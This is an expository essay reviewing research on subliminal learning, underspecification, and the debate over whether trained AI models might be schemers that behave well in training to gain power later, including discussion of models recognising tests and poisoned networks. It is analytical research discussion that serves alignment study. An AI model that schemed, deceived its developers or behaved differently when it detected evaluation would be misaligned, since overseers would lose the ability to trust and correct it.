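Filtering works best when a reviewer can see what is wrong with an example. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a reviewer sometimes cannot. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for instance, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models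 when the teacher and student shared the same base model.

The error b is a slight change in how often the teacher chooses certain numbers. No single sequence is wrong, so the error is visible only across many examples. One proposed explanation is that numbers and animal names share internal features, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's number choices also changes its preferences among animals.

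Nief and colleagues found the effect in more cases than before, but it was fragile. They trained student models on 10,000 examples from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using LoRA adapters of different ranks (a higher rank means more trainable weights). The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers.

| Adapter rank | Same system prompt as in training | No system prompt |
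|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |

The preference largely vanished when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) changed. It also disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead of an adapter, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1. The effect was strongest at an intermediate adapter rank, so it does not simply grow with the adapter's capacity to fit the data. The studies do not report that students reproduced every number, so they are not evidence about interpolation.

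Other attempts have given mixed results. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), number sequences from an OLMo teacher did not pass on a preference to a Qwen student, which named cats in 1.2 per cent of its answers, compared with 2.0 per cent before training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the strength of the effect varied substantially across 30 traits. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes another study that also found the effect only with low-rank adapters, but treated this as part of the mechanism rather than an artefact. It also cites evidence that ordinary text can carry a trait between different architectures, so the failures with numbers may not apply to richer data.

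Filtering can work if it compares models instead of inspecting content. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment in which Schrodi and colleagues eliminated the effect by excluding the tokens on which teacher and student made different predictions. A developer who receives only the finished data may not have the teacher to compare against.

A model can pick up a trait that is not in its training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model with a trait score a student model's outputs, then trained the student on those scores. The trait passed to the student in 17 of 48 experimental configurations, including some in which the student wrote only numbers. A set-up that worked for one pair of traits could fail for another. Where the trait did pass, filtering the student's text would have removed nothing, because the error was in the scores.

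## What a perfect training fit leaves undecided

Even perfectly accurate labels can leave a model's behaviour on new inputs undecided. Suppose the student with the spring now makes no reading errors but hangs only iron weights. A kilogram of iron has a volume of about 127 cubic centimetres, so two rules fit every reading exactly. The spring could stretch 1 cm per kilogram or 1 cm per 127 cubic centimetres. More readings with iron weights can't show which rule is right, and neither can a test on iron weights that the student set aside. But for a litre of water in a light plastic bag, the mass rule predicts a stretch of 1 cm and the volume rule predicts 7.9 cm.

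An interpolating learner has to use one of these rules or a mixture of them. Both fit perfectly, so only its inductive bias can decide. Suppose a linear model receives the mass in kilograms and the volume as its two inputs. The minimum-norm interpolator's prediction for the water then depends on the unit of volume:

| Unit of volume | Error on iron weights | Predicted stretch for a litre of water |
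|---|---|---|
| Litres | 0 | 1.1 cm |
| Cubic centimetres | 0 | 7.9 cm |

Volumes measured in cubic centimetres are large numbers, so a tiny coefficient on volume is enough to fit the readings, and the minimum-norm solution relies almost entirely on volume. If the volumes are in litres, the numbers are small and the solution relies mostly on mass. Nothing in the iron readings can correct a bad choice of unit. In the spurious-feature theorem, by contrast, the data contained enough information to find the right rule, but a learner that had to separate every example could not use that information.

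### Equal test scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those predictors may behave very differently under other conditions.

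One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model they use, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the data determine only this difference. With β = 0.2 and D = 10, infections grow by about 10 per cent a day, and they grow just as fast with β = 0.6 and D = 2. But at the peak, 15 per cent of the population is infected in the first case and only 1.5 per cent in the second. The pair of values that the fitting procedure returns depends on where it starts.

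D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, BiT, 30 times. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
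| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on damaged ones. Even on ordinary images, two copies with the same accuracy gave different answers for 16 per cent of the images.

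The researchers also pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. But the correlation between the models' gender associations for professions and actual employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some relied on stereotypes much more than others.

A theoretical result in the same paper covers minimum-norm interpolators that each have their own random features and are trained on labels without noise. For any one of these models, a small shift in the inputs can triple its error while barely affecting other models that had the same error on the original source. An interpolator can therefore be fragile even when it has memorised no noise.

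Comparing copies can reveal underspecification but can't rule it out, because the copies' scores will also agree if every copy learns the same wrong rule. For example, a thousand students who all recorded volume in cubic centimetres would all predict 7.9 cm for the water.

Recent work has repeated such comparisons for language models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new pretraining runs of small models in *PolyPythias*, with nine seeds at each of five sizes. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much the next-token probabilities of such models differ across seeds in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. Larger models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, but the smallest never did. Predictions agreed more for frequent words and function words than for rare words and content words, so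 the seed seems to matter more where the data have fewer examples.

Models can also reach similar behaviour using different mechanisms. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), copies of a 14-million-parameter model learned to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words at a similar pace, but the attention heads most important for this were in different layers. Similar scores therefore don't identify the mechanism, though the result does not show that the copies would behave differently in other settings.

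### Counting the models that would fit

The same uncertainty underlies a long dispute about whether advanced AI systems might only pretend to share their developers' aims. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines this possibility, using "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. The counting argument for expecting schemers is that an honest model needs fairly specific goals to score well, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would help it pursue any of them. More possible schemers than honest models would therefore fit the training data, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

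Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the argument, which says that many goals could lead to scheming and that, without a known reason why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He estimated the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model that is somewhat better than human-level, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has gone through standard pretraining and human feedback on long, realistic tasks.

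In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions answer all the training problems correctly. A function picked at random from these would get a new sum right about once in 20,000 attempts, but the network learned to add.

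Networks can also learn functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe experiments in which Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. These networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing scores 50. Ordinarily trained networks scored 98.5 per cent. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is not equally likely to produce every function that fits, and that counting those functions gives no information about which one it will produce. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

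The result of a counting argument also depends on what one counts. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one randomly picks the chord's endpoints, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. Similarly, counting possible goals, behaviours or network weights can give different odds of scheming. The post still accepts that counting provides some evidence, which Belrose and Pope deny.

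### Counting parameter settings instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He held that a sound argument should be based on counting the programs or parameter settings that produce a function, and that simple functions have far more of these than complex ones.

Suppose a model has 1,000 bits of parameters, and a general rule such as addition takes 100 of them. The other 900 can take any value, so 2^900 settings produce the rule. A memorising model might need 300 bits to store the training answers and another 300 to specify arbitrary answers on other inputs. That leaves 400 bits free for each of 2^300 possible memorising functions, or 2^700 settings in total. The single rule therefore has 2^200 times as many settings as all the memorising functions combined. The 300 bits for arbitrary answers don't affect this ratio,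 because they multiply the number of functions by 2^300 and divide the number of settings for each by the same factor.

Some evidence suggests that real training works roughly this way. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) studied the probability that an optimiser starting from random weights reaches a particular function with no training error. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, cite it as evidence that training favours functions that random weights often produce. They estimated how much of the parameter space around a trained network gives nearly the same behaviour. This region was smaller for a poisoned image network than for a normal one, and they could detect the difference using only training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. The method might eventually help to distinguish models that ordinary tests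 can't, but they do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

Double descent is also consistent with the idea that inductive bias selects among perfect fits, since there are few to select from at the interpolation threshold and many more beyond it. One objection is that developers often penalise large weights throughout training, so this bias should help at the threshold too. A strong enough penalty does remove the peak in test error there, but the model then no longer fits the training data exactly.

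The corrected count does not settle the argument about scheming. Suppose an honest model needs h bits to specify the intended goal, and a schemer needs s bits for the extra reasoning that makes it behave well strategically. The schemer's own goal takes up bits too, but if almost any goal will do, the number of possible goals cancels them out, as with the memoriser's arbitrary answers. Schemers then have 2^(h − s) times as many settings as honest models. With h = 50, they have about a million times as many if s = 30, and about a millionth as many if s = 70.

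One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that h is larger, because a model capable enough to be dangerous would already be able to plan and deceive. The commenter accepts that deception takes extra computation, which makes it less likely if training favours fast solutions. Carlsmith thinks this extra computation probably matters more than any advantage of a simpler goal. Nobody has measured h or s for a neural network, and Hubinger himself says that researchers don't understand the parameter space well enough to do the count properly.

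### How far good test scores bear on motives

Carlsmith replies to the overfitting comparison that learning that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes training avoid overfitting also makes it avoid schemers. In his example, a man called Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who didn't know his tastes would guess that he ate Chinese food. Bob also chose golf over the cinema, although the city has many more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have wrongly predicted his choice of leisure, but that is only weak evidence about where he ate.

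It isn't clear that it does. A memorising model behaves differently on training inputs and on similar new ones, so a held-out test exposes it. A competent schemer would behave well on both. By Bayes' rule,

odds of scheming after the test = odds before × P(results if scheming) / P(results if honest)

If both models would pass, the ratio of probabilities is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who started at 25 per cent should stay there, and so should someone who started at 0.1 per cent. Evidence that networks generalise well refutes the claim that all functions that fit are equally likely, but it doesn't establish how likely each one is.

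A test can be informative if the two models would act differently in it. Suppose a schemer would misbehave in 1 per cent of cases where it saw a real opportunity, and the model behaves well in 300 independent cases of this kind. A schemer would have only about a 5 per cent chance of behaving well in all 300, so an initial estimate of 25 per cent that the model is a schemer should fall to 1.6 per cent. But the calculation fails if the model recognises the cases as tests.

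Training cases that separate the rules can work well when the agent isn't strategic. Another commenter on the essay describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels fixed this. Many stranger rules would also have fitted the mixed levels, but training found the intended one. To do the same for scheming, developers would need training cases that the model could not distinguish from real opportunities to scheme, and these are much harder to construct than a level with a moved coin.

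Belrose and Pope also give direct reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. This is relevant evidence, but networks can still learn such sharp changes. Models did so when trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations, and on corrupted documents that shared a phrase. But the training data in those cases linked the behaviour to the cue, so they don't show that a model would learn to switch its behaviour without such a link.

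The other disagreement is about what a goal is. Belrose and Pope see a goal as only a way of summarising behaviour, not a separate part of the model that training could fill in many different ways. Carlsmith replies that explicit goals can explain actions, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York. If advanced models plan this way, it makes sense to ask which goal training gave them, even if counting the possible goals is a poor way to answer.

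### Variance across repeated answers

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach misbehaviour from another direction. They ask whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting unpredictably. To find out, they put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into squared bias and variance. They define

error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

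A value of 0 means that the model's errors are entirely consistent, and a value of 1 means that they are entirely inconsistent.

In benign overfitting, variance measures how much a learner's predictions change when it is retrained on data with fresh noise. Hägele and colleagues keep one trained model and vary only the random sampling of its answers and, in some tests, the examples in the prompt. The two measurements can give opposite results. Suppose the right answer to a question is 1. Model A has memorised a wrong label and always answers 0, but nine out of ten retrained versions would answer 1. Model B answers 1 nine times out of ten, and so does every retrained version of it. If each version's average answer is treated as its prediction, Model A has variance across retraining but none across sampled answers, while the reverse is true of Model B.

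| Model | Squared bias, repeated answers | Variance, repeated answers | Squared bias, retraining | Variance, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |

A memorised random error therefore counts mostly as variance in the theory of overfitting, but as bias in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Once fitted, the degree-five polynomial gives the same prediction every time, even though its error is all variance across training sets. So we cannot tell from a model's error-incoherence whether it has fitted noise harmlessly.

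Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Errors were more inconsistent on questions that took more reasoning. The same pattern appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain it. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance and left the bias unchanged.

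Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that advanced models working on complex tasks are more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If squared bias falls from 0.09 to 0.01 and variance from 0.03 to 0.02, error-incoherence rises from 25 to 67 per cent. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the paper switches between this technical meaning of incoherence and the everyday one. A model could vary in how well it carries out a plan while always pursuing the same aim.

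The method also needs a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they thought the training objective matched what developers wanted. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from the intended one. Their experiments don't measure the second part, which includes the systematic label errors that more data cannot remove. They worry that this part would come to dominate in capable models trained on a poorly specified objective.

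Consistent answers also don't show that the model has understood the task as intended. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed details from programming tasks so that the instructions allowed several readings. In one benchmark, ten attempts produced programs that all behaved alike on 50.3 to 73.0 per cent of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model. The prompt left the answer open in those tasks, whereas the training data left it open for the linear model with volumes in cubic centimetres, which predicts 7.9 cm for the water every time. Asking again would not have warned a user in either case.
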